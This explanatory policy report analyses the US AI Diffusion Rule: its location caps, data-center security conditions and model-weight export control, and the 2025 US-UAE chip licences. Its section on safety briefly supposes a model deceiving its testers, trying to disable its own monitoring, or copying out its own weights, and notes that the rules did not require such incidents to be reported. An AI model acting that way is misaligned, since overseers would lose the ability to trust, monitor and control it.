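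The caps could also tighten without the company sending anything abroad. If it retired 200,000 old H100s in the United States, its total would fall to 800,000 and its limit for the UAE to 56,000. The rule prohibited transferring or installing chips beyond the limit, so the 70,000 already in the UAE could perhaps stay, but the company could not add any. If it had started with exactly half its chips in the United States, it would have 300,000 of its 800,000 left there, and would appear to fail the 50% test at the next reporting date.

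Microsoft's first UAE licences covered about 6,800 H100-equivalents. Under the 7% cap, any company with a total of more than about 97,000 could have held that many there. The cap would have begun to restrict companies when they planned Gulf sites with hundreds of thousands of chips.

### What a company could do without the status

The caps were conditions of VEU status, which companies could choose whether to seek. According to the regulatory text, a company that BIS turned down for that status faced no new licence requirement and could still apply for ordinary licences. The same was presumably true of a company that never applied for the status.

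A US company without the status could use the licence exception to send chips to its own data centers anywhere in the allied group, and the 50% cap did not apply to it. It could, for example, have kept 20% of its chips in the United States and put 80% in Norway and Japan. US companies therefore had to keep half of their computing power at home only if they wanted to build on a large scale in the middle group.

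Outside the allied group, the company could use the low-volume exception for its first 1,700 H100s a year, and would need licences for more. The rule is unclear about how BIS would have treated those applications. One provision presumed approval for companies based in the allied group, while another presumed approval for exports to a middle-group country only up to that country's allocation, and called for refusal beyond it. Both provisions covered a US company's own data center in the UAE. BIS said in its FAQ that chips licensed to a company without VEU status would count against the host country's allocation, but it did not say which provision would apply once the allocation was used up.

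If the allocation did apply to US companies, universal status benefited the largest ones most. A company with a total of 714,000 H100-equivalents could put 50,000 in the UAE under the 7% cap, as many as the UAE's entire allocation for ordinary licences. A smaller company could in theory have placed more chips there without the status, but only by securing most of the allocation before others did. A start-up with 20,000 H100-equivalents had even less reason to apply, because its limit of 1,400 in any one middle-group country was below what the low-volume exception allowed in a year.

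National VEU status might have been another way for US firms to avoid the percentage limits. BIS said that companies from anywhere outside the embargoed group could apply, "with certain limitations". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes it as open to companies that were not eligible for universal status, which would exclude American ones. If BIS had accepted US applicants, a US company could have held up to 320,000 H100-equivalents in the UAE by 2027, even if it owned no chips in the United States.

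### What the caps would have meant for training abroad

The location caps were percentages of a company's total chips, so the permitted size of an overseas cluster grew with the company. A company with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents could put 70,000 in the UAE, and one with 5,000,000 could put 350,000 there. A company that grew fast enough could therefore have stayed within its location caps and still built a cluster in the UAE larger than the 320,000 limit that BIS set for national VEUs in 2027, a level it considered about a generation behind.

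Even the smaller cluster could have trained an advanced model. If its 70,000 H100s ran at 40% of their peak of 990 trillion operations per second, the time needed to reach 10^26 operations would be:

10^26 ÷ (70,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or about 42 days

The caps alone would not have kept such a training run out of Abu Dhabi. A separate condition barred approved companies from training a controlled model, even in part, outside the allied group without BIS's permission. For the most advanced models, this condition would have mattered far more than the 7% cap. The cap would mainly have limited the computing power available for running finished models and training less advanced ones, neither of which needed BIS's permission. It would also have limited how much a company could train in the UAE if BIS gave permission or later dropped the condition.

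The caps and the training condition did little to restrict an American developer inside the allied group. Our company could have trained its largest model on 500,000 chips in Norway without telling BIS about the training run, testing the model for dangerous capabilities or explaining what it was for. BIS acknowledged that exporting the chips to any country, even a close ally, increased the risk of theft or diversion. But it accepted that risk inside the allied group because it thought US developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead.

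The rule also did not stop people in the middle group from using models trained elsewhere. BIS imposed no new restrictions on access through apps or application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which software sends requests to a model. A bank in Riyadh could use the latest American model running in Virginia. BIS wanted to control where the largest clusters and model weights were located, and it considered remote use of a finished model an acceptable way to share the benefits.

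### The case for the caps

BIS justified the framework partly by the risk of diversion, citing reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. This is a good argument for worldwide licensing and for limits on unfamiliar buyers. It is a weaker argument for the location caps, because they applied only to companies that had already passed BIS's vetting and kept the chips in their own data centers.

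A better argument for the caps is that they would have kept most computing power in the United States and allied countries. A government can cut off the electricity to any data center on its territory, demand access or seize the machines, whoever owns them, and BIS required approved companies to have procedures against seizure. A company with no more than 7% of its chips in any one middle-group country could lose a whole site there and keep at least 93% of its computing power. The host government would also find it harder to extract concessions by threatening the site.

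The caps also linked growth abroad to growth at home. BIS argued that national security required the United States to keep its lead in AI, and that US companies had to build abroad to maintain that lead. But cheap power and generous state funding in the Gulf might have led companies to move most of their new construction there. Under the caps, they could accept such offers only if they built much more elsewhere. That would have been a real constraint on a company short of electricity in the United States, although it could have expanded in Canada or Norway as long as it kept half its chips at home.

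BIS also wanted the technology to spread in stages, which it expected would allow "the development of safety mitigations" before the largest clusters and most advanced models reached the rest of the world. This is the closest BIS came to a safety argument for limiting where the chips went. But a delay helps only if somebody uses it to study the models and fix their weaknesses, which the caps did not require.

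In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, written for the research institute RAND, Heim (2025) asked whether export controls could create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States. The rule gave foreign companies and governments a reason to join one. An Emirati company that met BIS's standards could hold 320,000 H100-equivalents of its own instead of competing for a share of 50,000. The guidelines made this depend on an arrangement between the two governments, so Washington could have bargained for commitments that no private contract would give it. Earlier, it had relied on Microsoft to obtain commitments from G42.

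### The case against them

Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft were among the companies that opposed the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, chip and AI executives expected it to hold back development, while European Union officials feared losing access to chips they needed. The companies could be right about the rule's drawbacks even though they had obvious commercial reasons to object. Nvidia would face limits on its sales to most countries, and the cloud companies would face limits on where they could build.

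The caps could treat a US company more strictly than a foreign one, which was the most awkward problem for BIS. From the third quarter of 2025, an Emirati company with national VEU status could have held about 80,000 H100-equivalents in the UAE, while a US company with a worldwide fleet of 1,000,000 could have held 70,000 there. By 2027 the Emirati company's limit would have been 320,000, and the US company would have needed a worldwide fleet of about 4.6 million to match it. This is hard to defend if American ownership makes a data center safer. BIS could have replied that the US company could build in many countries under one approval, while the Emirati company needed a separate approval for each country and an agreement between governments. But that does not explain the US company's lower limit in the UAE.

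BIS also explained its absolute limits better than its percentages. It said that the national VEU limits came from an analysis of the clusters needed to train the largest models. Where it introduced the location caps, it gave no similar reason for choosing 7% over 5% or 10%. A percentage cap does not go out of date as chips improve, but it gives the most room to the companies that are already largest.

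European officials could point out that the list of allies included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members and left out Poland, Greece and Portugal, although all three are in NATO. A company could freely put chips in Berlin but faced caps in Warsaw, even though both cities are in the same single market. The effect on Poland might have been smaller than it looked, because chips belonging to universal VEUs did not count against a country's allocation. Three US companies with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents each could together have put 210,000 in Poland, on top of the 50,000 available under ordinary licences. But US companies would then have owned most of Poland's computing power, which is unlikely to have satisfied a government that wanted its own AI industry.

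The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argued that the rule as a whole reserved the development of leading models for the United States and a few allies, dividing the world into two tiers. The limits for national VEUs support this description, since BIS deliberately set them a generation behind. The article also said the rule was very unlikely to work and might have the opposite of its intended effect. For example, countries in the middle group could turn to Chinese suppliers, and American companies would lose both the sales and the influence that comes with them.

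That risk depended on whether China could supply enough good chips. If BIS was right about how hard such chips were to make without American technology, Gulf buyers had few alternatives in 2025. They would have had more as Chinese manufacturers improved, and a government that resented the limits would have had a reason to invest in those alternatives early. The location caps probably carried less of this risk than the country allocations, because they limited American companies' own sites and left a Gulf buyer free to seek national VEU status.

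Another objection was to the rule's reach. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, called it sweeping and interventionist, because BIS would decide who could import advanced chips, how many, where they could go and how their owners had to guard them. BIS would have had to track allocations for well over a hundred countries, vet data center companies from around the world and check their reports twice a year. It had promised to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, "as appropriate". If it had fallen behind, US companies would have had to wait for permission to build in countries where they had previously needed none. The reports would also have been hard to verify. BIS could not have confirmed that a site in the UAE held 7% of a company's computing power without knowing how many chips the company owned everywhere else.

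## The security conditions for approved data centers and the control on model weights, 2024–2025

Validated end user (VEU) status came with location caps, which limited how many chips an approved company could place abroad, and with conditions on how the company guarded its chips, whom it served and which models it trained. BIS created the status for data centers in October 2024 and rewrote the conditions three months later in the AI Diffusion Rule, which also introduced a control on exporting model weights.

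### The programme of October 2024

The VEU programme had previously covered only China and India. BIS opened it to data centers in any country where the most advanced chips needed a licence, except embargoed countries, so companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia could apply. BIS expected about ten applications. In a press release, it said the change would ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity at data centers with advanced AI systems.

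An applicant had to describe its guards, cybersecurity, staff vetting and suppliers, and list its current and potential customers. BIS also asked for a plan stating how much computing power each end use would need. The applicant's government had to give the Commerce and State departments assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. A committee of officials from several departments then decided on the application, and BIS wrote to each successful applicant with conditions tailored to the risks. These might include admitting US inspectors or limiting how much computing power the company gave to customers of concern.

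Approved companies had to report twice a year on their stock of chips, how they were using their computing power and what each customer was doing with it. A company would presumably have had to mention a customer that was training a large model, although BIS did not ask about the model's size or abilities. The AI Diffusion Rule removed the description of use from these reports. After that, companies with universal status had to report only their chips, while those with national status also had to list their customers.

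BIS publishes the names of approved companies but not its letters to them, so outsiders could not have compared one company's conditions with another's. According to Nixon Peabody's *new data center validated end user authorization* (2024), BIS had not publicly named any approved data centers when the programme began.

### National status and the host government

In January 2025 BIS split the status in two and moved most of the conditions into a public list, Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Universal status was for companies based in the allied group and carried the location caps. BIS committed not to add requirements beyond the list when first approving these companies. National status covered one company in one country, and BIS could add requirements to suit the location.

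National status was the obvious choice for an Emirati company such as G42. The ceiling under that status started at 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025, rose by about 20,000 a quarter to 120,000 in early 2026, and then rose by about 50,000 a quarter to 320,000 in 2027. BIS set no figures for later years.

The rule was less clear about the host government's role. Supplement No. 10 made a company from the middle group eligible for national status only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, but under another section the US government "may" seek assurances before granting the status. BIS did not publish a standard text. In October 2024 it had said it would also consider the country's own export controls. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the national status of companies from the host country. It could also stop companies with universal status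 from operating there, so an American company could have lost its right to receive chips in Abu Dhabi because of a dispute between governments.

### Owners and suppliers

Several of the 19 paragraphs in Supplement No. 10 address the risk that China or another embargoed country could influence the operator. BIS would judge an applicant's ownership by the factors the US government uses for contractors that handle classified information, and would also review its finances, the backgrounds of its managers and any history of unauthorised technology transfers. The applicant had to report shareholdings and loans from companies based in embargoed countries, apart from very small stakes in some listed companies. It could not have ties to military or military-intelligence end users, including joint research.

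Applicants, including those from outside the US, also had to follow US rules on investing in sensitive Chinese technology. They had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in embargoed countries, or on telecoms equipment that US regulators list as a security risk. A hostile supplier might otherwise use its equipment to copy data or shut down the site. G42 had reportedly agreed in 2024 to remove Huawei's equipment and sell its Chinese investments. The new conditions would have required something similar of every approved company and allowed BIS to check compliance directly.

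### Buildings, networks and staff

The physical requirements mainly addressed theft and tampering. Server rooms could have no windows. The site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time, and had to meet parts of a Defense Department building standard. The operator also needed hardware and software that could detect and defeat tampering, and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

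For cybersecurity, BIS used the standards that protect the US government's own sensitive data. Sites had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the federal programme for approving cloud services, plus nine further controls from the same official catalogue. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year and make the result available to BIS. This assessment was probably the strongest check on the list, because it did not depend on the operator's word.

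The operator had to keep controlled model weights on machines that no other organisation used. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If someone could extract the weights within six months at the permitted speed, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For example, a model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the threshold would be:

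2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

A home internet connection of 100 megabits per second is about 100 times faster than that and could copy the model in less than two days. Any service with many customers would exceed the threshold, so in practice nearly all of them would have had to use the narrow API.

BIS required staff vetting because an employee can copy weights or let in an intruder without breaking through any of these defences. The operator had to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an embargoed country, or for an organisation on a US sanctions or export blacklist. A former employee of an ordinary Chinese company could work there after extra checks. BIS based the test on employment history rather than nationality, which seems sensible, although an operator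 in the Gulf would have struggled to verify an engineer's employment in China 15 years earlier.

### Tracking the chips

An approved company could not pass chips to anyone who was in an embargoed country, worked for a blacklisted organisation or was likely to divert them. It had to agree a security plan with the supplier for each shipment, check the contents on arrival and report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days. When it retired a chip, it had to wipe and dispose of it in a way that BIS could verify, to keep it off the second-hand market. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a government notice to exporters, introduced separate codes for the two kinds of status. Exporters would have declared their shipments under these codes, and BIS could have compared the declarations with the operator's own count.

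BIS also asked applicants for national status how they would verify that the chips had not left the country. It suggested using ping times, which measure how long a machine takes to answer a signal from a secure server nearby. A machine in Abu Dhabi should reply to a server in the same city within a few milliseconds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and Shanghai is more than 6,000 kilometres away, so the round trip to a machine there would take at least 60 milliseconds. The method could show that a chip had been moved to China, but not that a Chinese company was renting it in Abu Dhabi.

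### Customers and permitted uses

The conditions on customers were looser than those on chips. The operator had to keep checking its customers and could not let them use the chips for activities that the EAR's end-use controls prohibit, including work on weapons of mass destruction. It also could not support the military or intelligence services of embargoed countries, and it had to prevent uses that enabled human rights abuses, such as censorship and unlawful surveillance. This last ban covered every customer, including the host government, so a state-backed company in the Gulf might have found it hard to enforce.

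Supplement No. 10 contained no general ban on renting chips to Chinese companies. It expressly allowed approved companies to rent out computing power for running finished models. It restricted rentals for training only if the model was large enough to fall under the weights control, which began at 10^26 operations. A Chinese customer running 10,000 rented H100s at 40% of their peak speed could have reached half that amount in about five months. Other export controls might have stopped some of these rentals, but the supplement omitted the limit on computing power for customers of concern that BIS had suggested in October 2024. Universal status widened this gap, because its holders did not have to name their customers in their regular reports.

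### The condition on training

Approved companies needed BIS's permission to train a controlled model outside the allied group. They also needed permission to rent out computing power to a company based outside the group to train such a model, wherever the chips were. BIS published no criteria for granting permission.

For companies with national status, this condition greatly reduced the value of a high chip ceiling. If an Emirati company used all 320,000 of its H100-equivalents at 40% of peak speed, it would reach 10^26 operations in:

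10^26 ÷ (320,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 790,000 seconds, or about nine days

It could train smaller models or run finished ones without a time limit, but a longer training run on the full cluster would need permission.

The condition had an exception for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. A company could fine-tune a controlled model in Abu Dhabi with up to 25% of the operations used to train the original, so the allowance grew with the model. If a US company had trained a model in Virginia with 5 × 10^26 operations, it could have used another 1.25 × 10^26 in Abu Dhabi without asking BIS. That is more than enough to make a new model subject to the control. Supplement No. 10 did not define fine-tuning, so companies could have argued that it included long periods of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward.

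Approved companies also faced limits on where they could store controlled weights. A site outside the allied group had to be owned or operated by a company from the group and meet the cybersecurity, building and staff requirements. Microsoft could therefore have stored an advanced American model in its own UAE data center or in one it ran for G42, but G42 could not have stored the model at a site it both owned and ran.

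### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule created an entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The count included fine-tuning but not data collection. BIS used operations as a rough measure of a model's abilities because models generally improve with more computation, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

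BIS had two main reasons for controlling model weights. Someone who steals the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that developers build in to stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The thief can also copy the weights any number of times, so one theft may put the model permanently out of anyone's control.

The entry did not cover published weights. BIS thought that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. The entry also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model, because BIS reasoned that nobody would have a reason to steal a model if a better one was freely available. For example, if matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, the control would no longer apply to a closed model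 trained with 2 × 10^26.

Exporters needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, but a licence exception covered most recipients from the allied group. Under the regulatory text, BIS would start from a presumption of refusal only if the recipient was based outside that group, but the rule's introduction says that BIS would do so for every application.

Showing weights to a foreign employee can also count as an export even inside the United States, but BIS exempted the permanent employees of companies based in the allied group. The control therefore did not stop an American AI company from giving a Chinese engineer access to its weights, although the separate vetting rules for approved data centers might have.

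### Weights created abroad on American chips

BIS created a new foreign direct product rule to keep developers from avoiding the control by training their models outside the United States, in Abu Dhabi for example. The rule treated a data center much like a factory, with the chips and servers as "major components" of the plant and the weights as its product. If the hardware was subject to the EAR, so were any controlled weights produced on it, even if neither the developer nor the data center's owner was American. The weights remained subject to US rules even if they were later fine-tuned on other hardware.

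The table shows what would have happened if a developer had trained a controlled model on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi and then sent the weights to someone else.

| Recipient of the weights | Position under the rule |
|---|---|
| A French company in France | Licence exception |
| A US company's data center in Riyadh that met the security standards | Licence exception |
| An Emirati company in Abu Dhabi | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
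| The French subsidiary of an Emirati company | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| A company in China | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| Everyone, through publication | No licence needed |

Once a US company had the weights, it could have moved them among its own data centers in any country outside the embargoed group, as long as the sites met the security standards. Bringing them back to the United States would presumably not have needed a licence, because that would have been neither an export nor a reexport. But a company with VEU status would have needed BIS's permission for the training itself.

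The published condition on training applied only to companies with VEU status, so it would not have covered an Emirati developer that obtained its chips under an ordinary licence. A developer using the UAE's whole allocation of 50,000 H100-equivalents could have reached 10^26 operations in about 58 days. Unless its licence prohibited this, it could apparently have kept the weights on its own servers and sold access through an API, because creating the weights was not an export. It would have needed a licence for the weights only when it sent them to another company outside the allied group. BIS could therefore use the weights control to restrict who else received the model, but not to stop the developer from training it.

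The foreign direct product rule also would not have applied to a model trained entirely on hardware outside US jurisdiction. In January 2025 BIS considered advanced chips essential for training at this scale and had found that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. The rule would have covered fewer models if Gulf operators had turned to Chinese chips.

BIS also told American cloud companies to treat it as a red flag if a US subsidiary of a company based outside the allied group wanted to train a controlled model on their machines in the United States, because the subsidiary might send the weights to its parent. The cloud company was to ask about the customer's plans and make sure that someone applied for any licence required, or it risked liability for aiding a breach.

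BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so none of this took effect in practice. The strictest requirements for cybersecurity, buildings and staff would not have applied until 15 January 2026. Even so, Supplement No. 10 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in late August 2026.

### How much the conditions would have done for safety

Good security would have reduced some of the harm that a dangerous model could do. The storage rules and limits on data transfer would have made it harder for a spy, an employee or the model itself to copy the weights. Operators also had to log use of their systems, including outside use through APIs and fine-tuning, which could have helped them detect a customer planning a cyberattack. The ban on weapons work also applied to customers who used the model as its developer intended. These protections are useful, and developers do not always adopt them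 voluntarily.

BIS justified the control on model weights partly by the need to protect developers' safeguards, but it did not require developers to have any. A company whose model readily explained how to make a biological weapon would still have met the security conditions, as long as it kept the weights secure and did not knowingly help a customer build such a weapon.

Supplement No. 10 also did not require anyone to test what a model could do. The only official assessment of a model's abilities was the comparison with the best published model, for which BIS would accept technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. That comparison used an average of common benchmarks to decide which models were exempt from the control. A closed model with mediocre overall scores but unusual ability in virology might therefore have been exempt.

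Operators had to carry out a risk assessment of the data center, covering possible attackers, weak points, and the likelihood and consequences of an attack. The rules did not require anyone to assess what might happen if the model behaved in ways its developer had not intended, or if customers misused it on a large scale.

The incident reports had a similar limitation. BIS would have heard within 30 days about a missing crate of chips. It would also have heard about a customer's prohibited weapons work, because the operator had to report any condition it had failed to meet. But the operator would not have had to report a model that deceived its testers or tried to disable its own monitoring, unless this also breached a security condition.

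The exemption for publication was a larger gap. Supplement No. 10 states that it does not prevent a company from intentionally publishing model weights. A developer could therefore have guarded a model for months and then released it to everyone, including users in embargoed countries, without testing it first. BIS had a reasonable case for exempting open models in January 2025, since outside researchers use them to study risks and defences. That case depended on open models remaining less capable than the best closed ones, but BIS said only that the government would keep monitoring the risks.

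BIS could have done the most for safety when a company applied to train a controlled model in a country such as the UAE. It could have required capability tests, a plan for handling dangerous results, and reports during the training run as conditions of approval. This would have given the US government direct influence over the training of an advanced model, but only for approved companies and only outside the allied group. The rule did not require BIS to set these conditions, and it did not provide staff who could assess what companies submitted.

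## The US–UAE agreement and the first large licences, May to December 2025

On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with it. According to the announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". It promised a regulation to make the rescission formal and, later, a replacement rule, but gave no date for either.

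BIS's instruction to enforcement staff did not repeal the regulation. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that BIS had not yet published the formal notice needed to change the EAR. The worldwide licence requirement, country allocations and location caps therefore stayed in the text for 18 months, until November 2026, although BIS had said it would ignore them. In practice, BIS went back to the licence requirements of October 2023, under which exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

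However, BIS no longer had a national allocation to count those chips against and no longer applied the published security conditions for approved data centers. Officials could therefore license any number of chips for the UAE, on whatever terms they could negotiate.

### The terms that the governments published

Two days later, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi to unveil a data center campus with the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. The two governments issued a joint text of four short paragraphs. The US Department of Commerce published it as the *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, and identical wording appears on the website of the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). The governments agreed to launch a 1-gigawatt AI data center as part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus that would meet "robust US security standards", and to make it easier for Emirati funds to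 invest in the United States. The text does not specify the standards or the number of chips the UAE would receive.

The governments promised to set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the agreement and monitor progress. According to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*, the group held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, more than ten months later. By then BIS had already issued the first large licences.

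The US Department of Commerce said in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) that G42 would build the campus and operate it with several US companies. The computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, "and approved cloud service providers". The department did not say who would approve the other providers, or whether G42's own cloud business could be one of them. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion and would work with the United States on customer checks.

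The other document was a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). It gives the official version of the matching condition, under which the UAE would invest in, build or finance US data centers "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE. The UAE also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States, with strong protections against diversion. Neither term is in the joint text, so the governments probably have a longer agreement that they have not published.

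The promise about regulations could have been the most useful for security, because Emirati law can bind everyone who works in or rents from a data center in the UAE, including those not named in a US licence. But the White House did not mention a specific law or deadline.

A week after the ceremony, six companies announced the campus's first large project, Stargate UAE. According to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, G42 would build the 1-gigawatt cluster, and OpenAI and the US cloud company Oracle would operate it. Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems, and Cisco would provide networking and security. The announcement was vague about the role of the sixth partner, the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that it expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026, and that the UAE would also invest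 in its Stargate data centers in the United States.

The partners described the cluster mainly as a way to serve finished models to users across the region. None of these documents prohibits training models there.

### The terms known only from the press

The number of chips comes from unnamed sources. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025), in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, reported that the UAE could import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. One-fifth would go to G42 and the rest to US companies building data centers in the country. Freifeld, in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, gave the same figures for a preliminary agreement and added that it might run until 2030. One of her sources said a working group would later define an advanced chip and set the security requirements, which would mean the governments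 had discussed the quantity before settling the safeguards.

Both reports appeared while officials were still negotiating. In October, *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (NDTV, 2025), a Bloomberg report, still described a US plan to approve up to 500,000 chips a year. An article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC quotes Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, calling the partnership's quota "obviously substantial". If the quotation is accurate, a US official has confirmed that a quota exists, but not its size.

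The press also described the matching condition differently from the White House. Freifeld's sources said G42 would have to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built in the UAE. NDTV reported that the UAE would match the value of its chip shipments dollar for dollar. These versions could differ by billions of dollars, because a data center also needs land, buildings, cooling and a power supply. Under the White House's wording, the UAE might be able to meet the condition by financing American data centers that other companies had already planned.

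### The licences for American operators

The first licences went to US companies. Microsoft says that BIS approved its applications in September 2025, making it the first company to get licences for the UAE under the Trump administration. They allowed it to ship GB300 chips equivalent to 60,400 A100s, under "updated and stringent technology safeguards" that it did not describe. On the conversion used for its earlier licences, that is:

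60,400 × 4,992 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 19,100 H100-equivalents

With the chips it already had there, Microsoft could now hold about 25,900 H100-equivalents in the UAE. The January rule's 7% cap would have allowed this for any company with at least 370,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, so Microsoft may well have been able to install the same chips under that rule.

In October, NDTV reported that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for Oracle and other American companies operating in the UAE, but none for G42. A US official said the licences came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a similar amount in the United States. The timing of further licences would depend partly on how the UAE's investment plans developed.

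This is the clearest evidence that the matching condition affected licensing decisions, but the condition may not have been written into any licence. A term about Emirati investment would be hard to enforce against Oracle, which does not control what the UAE's funds buy. BIS more likely held back licences until it was satisfied with the investment plans. In that case, a later failure to invest would not breach a licence, but it could delay the next one.

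### The approvals for G42 and Humain

The US Commerce Department authorised chip exports directly to two Gulf companies on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). According to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

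G42's approval covered about a third of its reported share for one year. Humain's was small compared with its plan, announced the same day, to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said his company would continue to match in the United States what it built in the UAE.

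The approvals seem to have been less strict than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had suggested a few months earlier. NDTV quoted him telling lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips, "provided they're run by an approved American data center operator", and that the cloud provider would also have to be an approved American company. The November statement does not mention an American operator. The confidential licences may have required one, or the administration may have dropped the condition for these two companies.

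### What is known of the requirements

The Commerce Department has not published the requirements. It said that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about them and would monitor compliance on an ongoing basis. BIS may have been explaining terms it had already set, or some details may still have been open when it announced the approvals. The department did not say what the companies had to report, how often, or whether the reports covered customers and training runs as well as chips.

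G42 has said more. In its press release, which the news agency AAP carried as *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, it said the chips would operate within its "Regulated Technology Environment", a compliance system that it described as approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. In a later statement, G42 listed the main parts of the system:

- controls on entry to the buildings and access to the machines
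- staff screening and strict authorisation
- continuous monitoring and logging
- separation of the regulated machines from other systems

G42 said these controls followed the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. The January rule would have set a stricter standard, requiring FedRAMP High and a yearly outside assessment. G42 did not name an outside assessor. It also said it intended to verify the location of its chips and use cryptography to track how customers used them.

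Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) gives a fuller account, based largely on what G42 told its reporters. G42 said it used only Western hardware, kept its computing systems physically separate from its cameras and cooling equipment, and barred Chinese nationals from working in its data centers. This ban is broader in one way than the January rule, which screened staff by their past employers, but it would not exclude an Emirati or European who had worked for a Chinese intelligence contractor.

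Semafor also described monitoring that could detect changes in computing activity that might mean a customer was training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. This is the only publicly described part of G42's system that deals directly with training runs. It could alert G42 to a Chinese customer training a model under another name, but G42 did not say how large a run would have to be, or whether the company would have to inform BIS or stop the customer. Detecting a large run also reveals little about whether the model is dangerous.

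There is little outside evidence on the system. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) toured a G42 data center for *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*. G42 and Microsoft representatives told them that its security matched typical US commercial standards, and the researchers found no evidence to dispute this. But they questioned whether commercial security would be enough against state-backed attackers, in the UAE or the United States. By April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department had acknowledged G42's progress in building the system and called it "already operational".

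Other favourable accounts come from companies with an interest in the outcome. Brad Smith of Microsoft, which owns part of G42, credited G42 with "enormous progress" towards complying with US law (ARY News, *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*). Alvarez & Marsal, a consulting firm, disclosed in *Verifying The Stack* (2026) that it had helped design G42's system. It recommended giving third parties a formal role in overseeing AI data centers abroad, which would fill a gap but could also bring work to firms like itself.

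### The bargain beside the January rule

The country allocation in the AI Diffusion Rule was 50,000 H100-equivalents in total for 2025–2027. One year's imports at the reported ceiling of 500,000 chips would have been ten times that, even if each chip were no faster than an H100.

The chips would have been faster than H100s. Hawkins and colleagues reported that G42's share would amount to 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That share would be a fifth of 500,000 chips a year for three years, or 300,000 chips, so their sources seem to have counted each chip as 3.3 to 5 H100s. The table applies this range to the other figures.

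| | Reported or approved in 2025 | January rule |
|---|---|---|
| All chips for the UAE, 2025–2027 | 1.5 million chips, or 5 to 7.5 million H100-equivalents | 50,000 H100-equivalents, or up to 100,000 with government assurances, plus the chips of validated end users |
| G42's share, 2025–2027 | 300,000 chips, or 1 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, with national VEU status |
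| G42's approval of November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s, or 117,000 to 175,000 H100-equivalents | about 100,000 H100-equivalents at that date, with national VEU status |

The comparison with the country allocation exaggerates the change, because chips for approved data center companies would not have counted against that allocation. G42 is better compared with a company holding national VEU status. Hawkins and colleagues reported that G42 would get about four times what the January rule allowed, which is consistent with the rule's limit of 320,000 chips for such a company. G42's first actual approval was much closer to the January rule's schedule, which would have allowed an approved company about as many chips by the first half of 2026.

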